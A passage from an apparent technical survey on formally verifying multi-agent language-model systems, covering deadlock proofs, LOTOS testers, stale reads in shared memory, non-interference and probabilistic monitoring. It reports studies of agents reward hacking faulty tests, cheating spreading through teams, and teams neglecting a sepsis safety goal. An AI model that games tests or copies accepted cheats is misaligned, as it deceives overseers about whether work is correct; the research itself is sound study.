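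The strongest common form of strong fairness applies to every individual step of the transition system. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, in a finite system, this assumption guarantees that a goal will be reached exactly when the goal can still be reached from every reachable state. They also show that this is equivalent to reaching the goal with probability 1 when each step has a fixed, positive probability, whatever its value.

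The unconstrained philosophers satisfy this condition if nobody stops the run. From any configuration, all of them can release their forks, and then any one of them can pick up both of its forks while the others wait. Under strong fairness, every philosopher therefore eventually eats, even after the run reaches one of the two configurations that count as deadlocks in the benchmark.

This guarantee puts no limit on how long the philosophers wait. If all five hold their left forks and each releases with probability one in a million per timestep, the average wait before anyone releases is about 200,000 timesteps. The fixed probabilities may also be unrealistic. In the default version of the benchmark, the prompt shows only the present state, so while nobody eats, the same configuration produces the same prompts. An agent with memory sees a different history each time, and its chance of releasing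 may shrink as its record of waiting grows. If that chance halves at every timestep, there is a positive probability that the agent never releases. When each history is a separate state in the transition system, no state recurs, so no individual step is possible infinitely often. Strong fairness of steps, which is enough to prove progress in the small model, therefore rules out none of this system's infinite runs.

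Van Glabbeek and Höfner warn against assuming fairness by default. In their example, Bob keeps calling Alice, who can either answer or do something else. All the usual fairness assumptions imply that they will eventually talk, even though Alice may have decided never to speak to him again. Fairness is a reasonable assumption for a faulty network that loses messages at random. But a trained agent may have a stable habit, such as Claude's waiting without releasing its fork, and a proof that assumes fairness would miss it.

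They propose a weaker assumption called justness: if a group of components can take a step together, at least one of them eventually takes part in some step. Unrelated agents then cannot indefinitely delay two agents that share a file. Justness does not guarantee that a hungry philosopher eats if a neighbour keeps taking their shared fork, because the neighbour's meals count as steps. As with the two locks, the designer can prevent this with a rule for allocating forks, such as a queue.

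### The grab order as a theorem and as a prompt

The prompt that specifies a grab order numbers the philosophers from zero. Even-numbered philosophers must take the right fork before the left, and odd-numbered ones the left before the right. Each philosopher may reach for the second fork only after getting the first, and waits if the fork it needs is taken.

If everyone obeys, a philosopher with exactly one fork always holds its first fork. This is true at the start, when nobody holds anything. A successful first grab gives a philosopher its first fork, a second gives it both, and eating or releasing leaves it with none. Failed grabs and waiting change nothing. An even-numbered philosopher therefore never holds only its left fork, so the configuration in which everyone holds the left fork is unreachable. An odd-numbered philosopher never holds only its right fork, so the configuration in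 which everyone holds the right fork is also unreachable. The argument works for any table with at least two philosophers, without checking each size separately.

It also gives a bound on how long the group can go without eating. If philosophers wait for each other in a circle, the circle must include the whole table, because two neighbours share only one fork. A circle around the whole table is one of the two excluded configurations. So while nobody has both forks, at least one philosopher needs a fork that is free, and someone takes it at the next step. The number of held forks keeps rising, and after at most $N$ steps someone has two. The bound needs no fairness assumption, but it requires every philosopher to take its next fork whenever that fork is free.

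Individual philosophers can still starve even though the system is free of deadlock. The right fork of each philosopher is the left fork of the one with the next number, so philosophers 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, and so do 2 and 3. The lower-numbered philosopher wins every tie. Following the rules by hand for 30 timesteps gives philosophers 0 to 4 6, 0, 10, 0 and 6 meals, respectively. After 15 timesteps all forks are free again and the pattern repeats, so philosophers 1 and 3 would never eat, however long the episode lasted. No fairness assumption changes this, because the tie rule leaves the system only one possible run.

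In the experiment, the grab order was given only in the prompt, and Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 episodes. The 95% interval for the deadlock rate extends to 16.1%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no deadlocks in 20 episodes would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

The other measurements are better evidence of whether the agents followed the rule. Twenty-two meals in 30 timesteps is 0.733 per timestep, and the distribution above gives a sharing score of 0.409. Hasan and BusiReddyGari report exactly these two averages, with no variation between episodes, so the agents almost certainly followed the rule in all of their roughly 3,000 decisions. If they did, all 20 episodes passed through the same 15 of the 243 possible fork configurations. The episodes therefore do not show whether the agents would follow the rule in the other 228, or after a neighbour had broken it.

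A few violations need not cause a deadlock. Five philosophers can all hold their right forks only if both odd-numbered ones break the order, and can all hold their left forks only if all three even-numbered ones do. One agent breaking the order cannot produce either situation, though it can starve a neighbour by keeping their shared fork. Experiments have to measure how likely two violations are to coincide, and copies of one model may well make the same mistake at the same time.

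The proof also depends on what the tools allow. In the first benchmark, a philosopher releases both forks at once, but in the June benchmark a philosopher can put down one at a time. An even-numbered philosopher holding both forks could put down the right one and keep the left, so the rule would have to forbid this too. The proof would not need to assume that agents obey the rule if software blocked them from taking forks out of order, or generated their programs from a shared protocol.

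*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for agents that sleep while they wait for replies. In the proof, an arrow runs from agent $a$ to agent $b$ if $a$ is asleep waiting for $b$. When an awake agent sends a request, the software wakes the recipient and cancels anything it was waiting for. The new arrow therefore points to an agent with no outgoing arrows, so it cannot complete a cycle. When an agent goes to sleep without waiting for anyone, the software removes all arrows pointing to it, and any agent left with nothing to wait for wakes up. The agents can therefore never all be asleep while one of them is waiting, because the arrows from that agent would have to lead either around a cycle or to a sleeping agent that waits for nobody, and the updates prevent both. The argument holds whatever the language model writes, provided the software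 carries out these updates without race conditions. It does not rule out livelock, since two agents can keep waking each other with new requests forever.

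## Unwanted interaction between agents

Agents can interact in unwanted ways even if they never block each other. One may book a flight for a date that another has just changed, or skip a test because it assumes that another agent will run it. Unwanted interaction takes two forms, which need different checks. A *forbidden pattern* is an order of events that the designer wants to rule out, such as a payment before its approval. A log of one run is enough to recognise it. *Content influence* means that one agent behaves differently because of the content of another agent's message. A log cannot establish this, because it records what the agent did but not what it would have done after a different message. That requires comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the message.

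### Feature interaction in telephone networks

Telephone engineers in the 1990s called a similar problem feature interaction, in which two services that each work alone interfere when a customer uses both. Wiet Bouma and Han Zuidweg, of the Dutch telephone company, wrote a small example in LOTOS, and Korver (1997) checked it exhaustively in *Detecting feature interactions with CAESAR/ALDEBARAN*. Abbreviated dialling replaces a short code with a full number, and call screening blocks calls to the numbers on a list. Screening worked alone. With both services active, the network screened the short code before expanding it, found no match and connected a call that it should have blocked. When the services ran in the opposite order, the network rejected the call. The model covers a single call and has 23 states and 26 transitions.

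Korver also found a mistake that earlier testing had missed. The requirement for abbreviated dialling still held after he switched that service off, because the model started with the destination address already filled in. A check that passes without the feature does not show that the feature works. Likewise, in a model of agents, if a check on payments still passes after the modeller deletes the approval step, the model or the check is wrong.

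When a developer adds an agent to a deployment, as when a telephone company adds a service, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. *Feature Interaction Detection using Backward Reasoning with LOTOS* (Stepien and Logrippo, 1995) studies one pair, three-way calling and call waiting, by executing the specification backwards as well as forwards. *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS* (Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes, 2005) adds a lightweight first step. It looks for contradictions in a short logical description of the features, then tests the interactions they suggest.

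### Three forbidden patterns as checks

Korver's method uses a tester, a small LOTOS process that runs alongside the system and performs a special action, `error`, when a property fails. For the rule that no payment precedes its approval, a tester is

```
process Unapproved [approve, pay, error] :=
     approve; Approved [approve, pay, error]
  [] pay; error; stop
endproc

process Approved [approve, pay, error] :=
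     approve; Approved [approve, pay, error]
  [] pay; Unapproved [approve, pay, error]
endproc
```

The modeller composes it with the system and hides everything except `error`:

```
hide approve, pay in
  ( System [approve, pay] |[approve, pay]| Unapproved [approve, pay, error] )
```

If the complete transition system contains no `error` step, no run of the model breaks the rule. This is also an equivalence check, since the expression is then trace equivalent to `stop`. The tester accepts both actions in both of its states until it finds a violation. If it refused an action, the system could not perform it, and the check would silently skip the runs that include it.

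Korver warns that a modeller can introduce errors while turning a property into a tester. Leaving this step to a language model is also risky. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

LOTOS actions occur one at a time, so if the model represents each edit as a single action, a check that two agents never edit the same record at once will always pass. The modeller has to give each edit separate begin and end actions. The tester then performs `error` if `beginB` occurs between `beginA` and `endA`, or if `beginA` occurs between `beginB` and `endB`.

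To check the rule that no agent acts on data that changed while the agent was deciding, the tester tracks agent A's knowledge of one record. The table gives the tester's next state after each action.

| State of the tester | A reads | B changes the record | A acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has read nothing | current | nothing read | nothing read |
| A's information is current | current | out of date | nothing read |
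| A's information is out of date | current | out of date | `error` |

If two agents repeatedly read a record and then write to it, with no protection, the shortest violation has four steps: A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes. Ordinary code can prevent this by making A hold a lock from its read until its write, so that B cannot write in between, or by letting both agents proceed and rejecting A's write if the record has changed since A read it. Either way, the property holds even for unconstrained agents.

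### Stale decisions in shared memory

Khan studied this pattern and several related ones in June 2026, using TLA+ and Verus. TLA+ is a language for describing concurrent systems as state machines, and its checker, TLC, searches all their states. Verus proves properties of programs written in Rust. Khan divides an operation into reading, generating and writing, and agents also read the list of available tools. Khan identifies five anomalies.

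| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | another agent changes a value that this agent has read but not yet acted on |
| Phantom tool | a tool disappears between the agent's choice of it and the call |
| Causal cascade | an operation survives although it relied on a write that the system later undid |
| Tool-effect reordering | the effects of an agent's tool calls occur in a different order from the calls |
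| Split view | two agents read different values of the same item from separate copies of the memory |

Suppose operations $i$ and $j$ belong to different agents, and $i$ reads a cell $c$ that $j$ writes. Stale generation occurs if

$$r_i < w_j < w_i \quad\text{and}\quad v_i(c) \neq v_j(c),$$

where $r_i$ is the time at which $i$ reads, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the times at which the two operations write, $v_i(c)$ is the value that $i$ read and $v_j(c)$ the value that $j$ wrote. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the 14th.

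TLC produced an example of every anomaly except split view, in models with at most two agents, two cells and four operations. The example for stale generation has five states. An example from a small model also exists in every larger one, because the extra agents can stay idle. But a search that finds no anomaly in a small model does not rule one out in a larger model. Khan's largest complete search covered 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds, in a model of the code-generation system CodeCRDT with two agents, one cell and three operations. With three agents and six operations, TLC passed 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing. TLC also found a counterexample to the idea that agents are safe if they always read a correct copy of the memory. The value was correct when the agent read it but went out of date afterwards.

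Khan used Verus to prove that two mechanisms, locking and validation, prevent stale generation in every reachable state. Validation rejects an operation if anything it read has changed. The proofs are not limited to the small sizes that TLC could search, but they assume that Rust's standard locks work as documented.

Khan then ran agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three constructed workloads, with 100 sessions per table entry. Each entry gives the share of sessions with stale generation. These runs used a common, weaker variant of the validation that skips operations without a write.

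| Workload | First run | Repeat without protection | Locking | Validation of writes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner, then an executor | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A reporter, a triager and an engineer handle a ticket | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The scheduler made the editor and the reviewer both read the document before either wrote to it, so the 100% result was certain as long as both followed their instructions. A process model that included this scheduler would have produced the same result without calling GPT-4o. For the planner and executor, a model would have shown that the anomaly can occur only if an agent departs from its role. Only the triage figure required an experiment, because it depended on the order in which the agents chose to read and write. The remaining 3% in that workload came from triagers that read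 an early version of the ticket and passed the task on without writing anything. A tester that monitors only write operations would miss these cases too.

A stale read does not always change an agent's decision. Khan gave the agents the up-to-date value in flagged cases and checked whether their decisions changed. They changed in all 43 cases for the reviewer, 18 of 33 for the engineer and none of 100 for the editor, which wrote a new text regardless of what the document contained. Stale reads therefore affected a decision in only about 30% of the 143 cases in the editor and reviewer workload.

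This comparison relies on Khan's assumption that a language model's input determines its output. The proofs do not use the assumption, because they concern the recorded reads and writes, whatever produced them. The assumption is needed to conclude that an agent would have decided differently if it had seen the new value. An agent that samples its output can make different decisions from the same input, so some of the engineer's 18 changes may be unrelated to stale data.

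Preventing stale generation took fewer tokens than Khan expected. Full validation did not detectably change the average number of tokens per session, though a more sensitive paired comparison showed an increase of about 8% on the planner workload. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on the triage workload. When Khan made more agents compete for the same data, the extra tokens used by validation rose in proportion to the share of rejected operations, at roughly one additional generation per rejection. Token counts don't include lost work, however. In the editor and reviewer workload, validation and locking both discarded the reviewer's write in every session.

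Deployed software has a simpler version of the problem, the lost update. In deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list appeared while the agents worked and vanished when they finished. The application uses LangGraph, a framework in which workflow steps share named channels. A later step had written an empty value to the list's channel, and by default the last write replaces earlier ones. Khan reproduced the loss without any language model and showed that a rule for merging writes prevents it. When the developers added such a rule, it conflicted with another component that had declared the same channel differently, and removing the rule brought the bug back. In Letta, a system in which agents share blocks of memory, Khan asked four agents to append to the same plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

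These patterns do not always show up in logs. LangGraph's standard component for tool calls runs all the calls from one turn at the same time. Khan gave GPT-4o-mini a five-step task, with simulated tool delays, that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. In 22 of 30 runs the effects occurred out of order, and in some runs traffic started before the database existed. The transcript still listed the results in the intended order, so a tester has to observe the effects directly. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem.

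It is unclear how often stale generation occurs in practice. It appeared in 90 of 100 sessions of a standard example with a shared workspace, and in none of 500 sessions across five examples without one. Khan also searched 600 published traces from existing multi-agent systems and found no cases, but few of those traces contained the sequence of reads and writes on shared data that stale generation requires.

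### Non-interference

Testing for content influence requires a comparison, and computer security has an exact one called non-interference, which means that what one party does makes no difference to what another can observe. Ryan and Schneider, in *Process Algebra and Non-interference*, credit the idea to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer and note that difficulties with non-deterministic systems led to many competing definitions. Focardi (1995), in *A Classification of Security Properties for Process Algebras*, adapted several of these to labelled transition systems. Focardi and Gorrieri (2001), in *Classification of Security Properties*, compared many of them in one framework.

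One version is easy to write in LOTOS. Let `a1, ..., an` be the gates of agent A. The modeller compares

```
hide a1, ..., an in System
System |[a1, ..., an]| stop
```

The first expression lets A act but hides its actions, while the second prevents A from acting by making it synchronise with `stop`, which can perform no actions. If the two expressions are weakly bisimilar, the other agents cannot tell whether A was active.

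Suppose A and B share one lock, and B repeatedly takes and frees it. If A always frees the lock after taking it, the two expressions are weakly bisimilar. B may have to wait, but weak bisimulation ignores delays, and it also ignores the possibility that A keeps the lock busy forever. Now suppose A may stop while holding the lock:

```
process A [takeA, freeA] :=
  takeA; ( freeA; A [takeA, freeA] [] i; stop )
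endproc
```

With A's actions hidden, the system can reach a state in which B can never take the lock again. No such state exists when A cannot act, so the check correctly fails. Comparing traces would have missed the difference, because B can perform the same sequences of actions in both cases.

The check gives its strongest result when there is no path of influence. Let $R$ be the rest of the system, and suppose that $A$ and $R$ share no gate and neither terminates. Hiding A's gates in `A ||| R` makes all of A's visible actions internal, and they change nothing in $R$. Forbidding those actions also leaves $R$ unchanged, so both expressions are weakly bisimilar to $R$. The argument does not depend on how A or the other agents choose their actions, so it holds for any trained policy. It also extends to probabilities, provided that the scheduler ignores A and the other agents' policies depend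 only on their own histories. However, the claim that no path exists may be wrong. For example, Anthropic's three translating agents had no message channel between them, but they shared a machine on which they could kill each other's processes.

When a path does exist, passing the check means much less. Consider an agent that may receive messages and may be honest or cheat:

```
process B [msg, honest, cheat] :=
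     msg; B [msg, honest, cheat]
  [] i; honest; B [msg, honest, cheat]
  [] i; cheat; B [msg, honest, cheat]
endproc
```

Hiding `msg` leaves an internal loop, while forbidding `msg` removes the loop. The two resulting systems are weakly bisimilar, so the check passes, even though a message might raise the probability of cheating from 5% to 90%. The transition system contains the same two options before and after the message and doesn't record their probabilities.

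This also means that non-interference, unlike a safety property, can hold for an over-approximation and fail for the deployed system. If the real agent sometimes cheats after a message but never without one, that difference does not appear in a model that always allows cheating. The unconstrained process is the worst case, because no message can change what it may do.

The check can also miss differences in what messages say. If every message has the label `msg`, a warning and instructions for cheating are the same action in the model. A related check runs the system with two different message contents and tests whether the results are equivalent. If the labels and states leave out the content, the two systems are identical by construction, so this check always passes.

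Recording the content would not be enough. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues point out that equivalence checks on a non-deterministic system assume that the open choices are settled in the protocol's favour. Suppose a process can output either $x$ or $y$, whichever of two secrets it holds. The process with one secret is equivalent to the process with the other, but if whatever makes the choice knows the secret and picks $x$ for one and $y$ for the other, the output reveals the secret. Alvim and colleagues conclude that trace equivalence, testing equivalence and bisimulation are all unsafe for this purpose. A learned agent is a clear example of the danger, because it reads the message before settling the choice that the model left open.

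### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured content influence directly. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the problem, while cheating agents usually deliberately wrote code that returned the wrong answer.

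Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, the software labelled this code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. Vaid fixed the design of all 17 experiments in advance and ran 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

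Further experiments changed one thing at a time.

| Change in what the agents saw | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record instead of none | GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| The same | GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| A line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| An honest teammate's warning in the chat, with the cheat unlabelled | GPT-5.6-luna | 64% | 21% |

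The high starting rate of 44% seems to come from one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they read this sentence alone, compared with 4 of 68 in a team without it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings worked mainly before a cheat was accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record labelled it as accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of the time against 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. The gap narrowed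 to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

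A process model of the network would have helped to interpret these numbers, because it shows what each agent can see. Only six agents could see the planted cheat in the first round, about 3% of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so most of the early 11% must have another cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. Some agents in the network probably began to cheat because they saw honest agents fail, and their neighbours then copied them.

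A model could also have shown that the software would accept cheats and reject every correct solution, but only if the modeller knew that the test was wrong. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. This rule has the same form as the one about payments and approvals, so software can enforce it and a checker can prove that it holds. If the software kept rejected code out of the record, a checker could also prove that no agent reads a rejected cheat there. Agents could still invent their own cheats, and nobody has tested whether removing rejected code stops cheats from spreading.

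No such model could represent the jump from 4% to 94%. Agents sometimes cheat without having seen cheating, so a faithful model includes the cheating step whether or not the agent has seen any, as process `B` does.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Content influence can also lead agents to leave something undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to treat at least 95% of the patients who had sepsis, and the business goal was to spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people,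 which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

In each team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message each other. A second task was to build a news recommender, with a goal for readership and a limit on misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' safety scores were than those of single agents. Each model and set-up had about 30 runs. For sepsis, the score is the share of sepsis patients treated. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

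| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so its result on one task would not have predicted its result on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 18 points after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for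 whether anyone noticed harm, and to 4 after also adjusting for attempted fixes. These behaviours were not randomly assigned, so the analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap. On the news task, they accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the teams' average score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the total gain to 32 points. This combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task. All the models came from one developer, so the remedies may work differently with models from other developers.

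A designer could have written a rule that someone must test the whole program before the team delivers it. A checker would have found a violation in which the manager assigns eight modules, the programmers finish them and the team delivers without that test. But a single unconstrained agent or a safety lead can also skip the test. Appointing a lead changes the wording of an assignment but not the gates or the possible actions. If the model omits that wording, the check therefore gives the same result for the original team and the team with a lead, although their measured scores differ by 26 points.

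The rule becomes provable if software blocks delivery until the test has run. Requiring the test might not achieve much on its own, since 18 of the 24 points remained after adjusting for testing, and agents that saw bad results often did nothing about them. The software could instead measure the share of sepsis patients treated and reject any program below 95%. If it also enforced the spending limit on the same patients, no program could pass and the team could never deliver.

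## Probabilistic models estimated from agent runs

A transition system shows which steps are possible but not how likely they are, so it has the same steps for an agent that cheats in 4% of runs as for one that cheats in 94%. If the model also includes the probability of each step, a program can compute how likely a bad event is, as well as whether it is possible. For a learned agent, however, those probabilities have to be estimated from recorded runs, so the result is only as accurate as those estimates.

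### Chance and open choice

The simplest probabilistic model, a Markov chain, replaces every choice in a transition system with a random one. It has a set of states, an initial state and, for each state $s$, a probability $P(s, s')$ of moving next to each state $s'$. The probabilities for each $s$ add up to one and depend only on $s$, not on the path that led there.

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action to something outside the model and gives the probabilities of the states that may follow. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines these probabilities with a function $Tr$, where $Tr(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over the next state if action $a$ is available in state $s$. In an example from *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross, 2026), an agent on a slippery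 grid moves right and reaches the intended tile with probability 0.8. Fixing the agent's policy resolves every choice of action and leaves a Markov chain.

A probabilistic transition system is the closest of these models to LOTOS. Each step has the form $q \xrightarrow{a} \mu$, where $\mu$ is a distribution over states, and a state may have several steps with the same label. An ordinary transition system is the special case in which every $\mu$ gives probability 1 to a single state. van Glabbeek, Groote and de Vink (2025), in *A Complete Axiomatization of Branching Bisimilarity for a Simple Process Language*, define a small process language with such steps. It has an open choice, written $+$, and a probabilistic choice, written ${}_r\oplus$, which takes its left side with probability $r$. In this language, an agent that picks $a$ nine times out of ten and $b$ otherwise is

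$$\tau \cdot \bigl(\partial(a \cdot P)\ {}_{0.9}\oplus\ \partial(b \cdot Q)\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is the internal action and $\partial$ marks a process as one outcome of the draw. The language has no recursion, so it cannot describe an agent that runs forever.

In Gross's example, the agent chooses and the environment follows chance. Models of learned agents usually need the opposite. A policy is by definition a probability distribution, so the model assigns probabilities to the agent's sampled actions. The order in which the scheduling software serves requests, the behaviour of users and the text that an attacker writes may have no stable frequencies, so a careful modeller leaves them as open choices. Message loss could be modelled in either way, since an engineer can measure a network's loss rate, but that rate means little if an attacker controls the network. The checker then computes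 the highest and lowest probability of an event over all ways of settling the open choices.

### Computing a probability

In the earlier example with two agents and two locks, suppose each agent does its job once. Each is prompted to take lock R before lock S and does so with probability 0.9. The scheduler chooses which agent moves next. If it runs the same agent for the first two moves, that agent gets both locks and can finish without deadlock. If it runs the other agent second, they deadlock whenever their first choices are different locks.

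| First agent has taken | Deadlock probability if the same agent moves next | Deadlock probability if the other agent moves next |
|---|---|---|
| R (probability 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 |
| S (probability 0.1) | 0 | 0.9 |

Let $x_s$ be the highest probability of deadlock from state $s$. It is 1 in a deadlock and 0 in any state from which no deadlock is reachable. Everywhere else,

$$x_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a)(s')\, x_{s'},$$

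where $a$ ranges over the scheduler's options. The worst scheduler always runs the other agent second, which gives $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. With a minimum in place of the maximum the result is 0, achieved by a scheduler that lets one agent finish before starting the other. A scheduler that tosses a fair coin before each move gives 0.09. Over ten independent rounds, the probability of at least one deadlock is 86% with the worst scheduler, 61% with the coin and 0% with the best.

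When a model has loops, its equations depend on each other, and probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM solve them together. Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of checking necessary when an agent's behaviour is random.

### Why exact equivalence is too strict

Probabilistic bisimulation extends ordinary bisimulation by comparing how likely the matching steps are. For a Markov chain whose states carry labels, an equivalence relation $R$ is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two related states $s$ and $t$ have the same label and

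$$P(s, C) = P(t, C)$$

for every class $C$ of related states, where $P(s,C)$ is the total probability of moving from $s$ into $C$. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, give a version that also covers infinitely many states.

An agent that cheats with probability 1.0% at each step is not bisimilar to one that cheats with probability 1.1%, and the result is the same if the second agent cheats 90% of the time. This is a bigger problem when the probabilities are estimated from logs, because the estimates vary between samples. If one log shows an agent taking some step in 31 of 184 cases, a second log of the same agent might show 28. The resulting chains would be inequivalent even though they model the same agent.

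Exact equality is reasonable when ordinary code guarantees it. In *Semantic Fusion*, Zaichyk (2026) proves a bisimulation theorem, with a probabilistic version, for agents that share a memory. The theorem relates each agent's local execution to the part of the memory that the agent may use. It covers learned agents because software validates every update before it enters the memory, but it does not compare one policy with another.

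Internal steps again need care. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two identical copies of a process, nobody outside can observe the toss. Van Glabbeek and colleagues designed their probabilistic branching bisimulation to ignore such tosses. They found that earlier definitions either distinguished some processes that differ only by such a toss or were not congruences under parallel composition.

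### Distances between processes

A more useful question is how far apart two agents are. For events that depend on the first $k$ steps, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents give to any one event. To bound it, Bian and Abate use a relaxed bisimulation. A symmetric relation $R$ is an $\varepsilon$-bisimulation if related states have the same label and, whenever $s\,R\,t$,

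$$P(t, R(T)) \geq P(s, T) - \varepsilon$$

for every set $T$ of states, where $R(T)$ contains all states related to a member of $T$. In other words, $t$ can match any move of $s$, apart from a share of at most $\varepsilon$.

Now run two such agents side by side, matching their moves as far as possible. Each step fails to match with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so all $k$ steps match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. Bian and Abate prove that the distance is therefore at most

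$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 200$, this is $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$. Two agents whose next-step distributions never differ by more than 0.001 can therefore differ by about 18 percentage points in the probability of some event over 200 steps. They reach this bound if one agent never deletes a file and the other deletes one with probability 0.001 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the bound rises to about 63 percentage points. Keeping it below 1 percentage point over 200 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00005.

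Many pairs of agents differ much less than the bound allows. The agents that cheat 1.0% and 1.1% of the time also differ by 0.001 per step, but their probabilities of cheating at least once in 200 steps are 86.6% and 89.1%. The bound can be large even when two agents produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. This happens if one agent tosses a coin now and acts on it later, while the other tosses the coin only when it acts. These two agents are not $\varepsilon$-bisimilar for any $\varepsilon$ below one half.

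A looser definition in the literature gives no such guarantee. It compares probabilities only for sets that contain every state related to any of their members. For example, the chance of a bad event might rise from 0% to 100% across a row of 101 states, in steps of one percentage point, with each state related to its neighbours. Any such set then contains either all 101 states or none of them. Two agents therefore satisfy the looser definition when one moves to the first state and the other to the last, even though after two steps the first agent is certain not to have caused the bad event and the second is certain to have caused it.

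Computing the best $\varepsilon$-bisimulation for $n$ states takes time of order $n^7$, and $n^7$ is about 34 billion for 32 states. Knowing $\varepsilon$ at all is harder. Bian and Abate show that a modeller may merge states into groups if, within each group, the states' distributions over the next group are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. In their example of a weather model with continuous humidity, they divided the humidity scale into 1,000 intervals and computed a 36.5% probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. The guaranteed error was 0.3 percentage points and the true error about 0.04. They could guarantee that bound because they had a formula for the weather. For a learned agent, the condition covers every history in a group, including those nobody has recorded.

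### ProbGuard: from logs to a chain

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates a Markov chain from an agent's past runs and uses it to warn of future violations. An expert first chooses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away longer than some limit". Each combination of answers is one state, so $n$ predicates give at most $2^n$ states, and the expert excludes impossible ones.

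The probabilities come from counts. If the logs contain $n_i$ steps out of state $i$, of which $n_{ij}$ lead to state $j$, and domain rules permit $k_i$ different next states, the estimate is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

Adding 1 to each count gives every permitted step a nonzero probability, even if it never appeared in the recorded runs. But the probability it gives an unseen step is arbitrary. With 184 recorded steps from a state and four permitted next states, an unseen step gets 1/188, or about 0.5%, whether its true probability is 5% or one in a billion.

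In one of the chains that Wang and colleagues show, the agent goes from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "in the kitchen, stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true probability:

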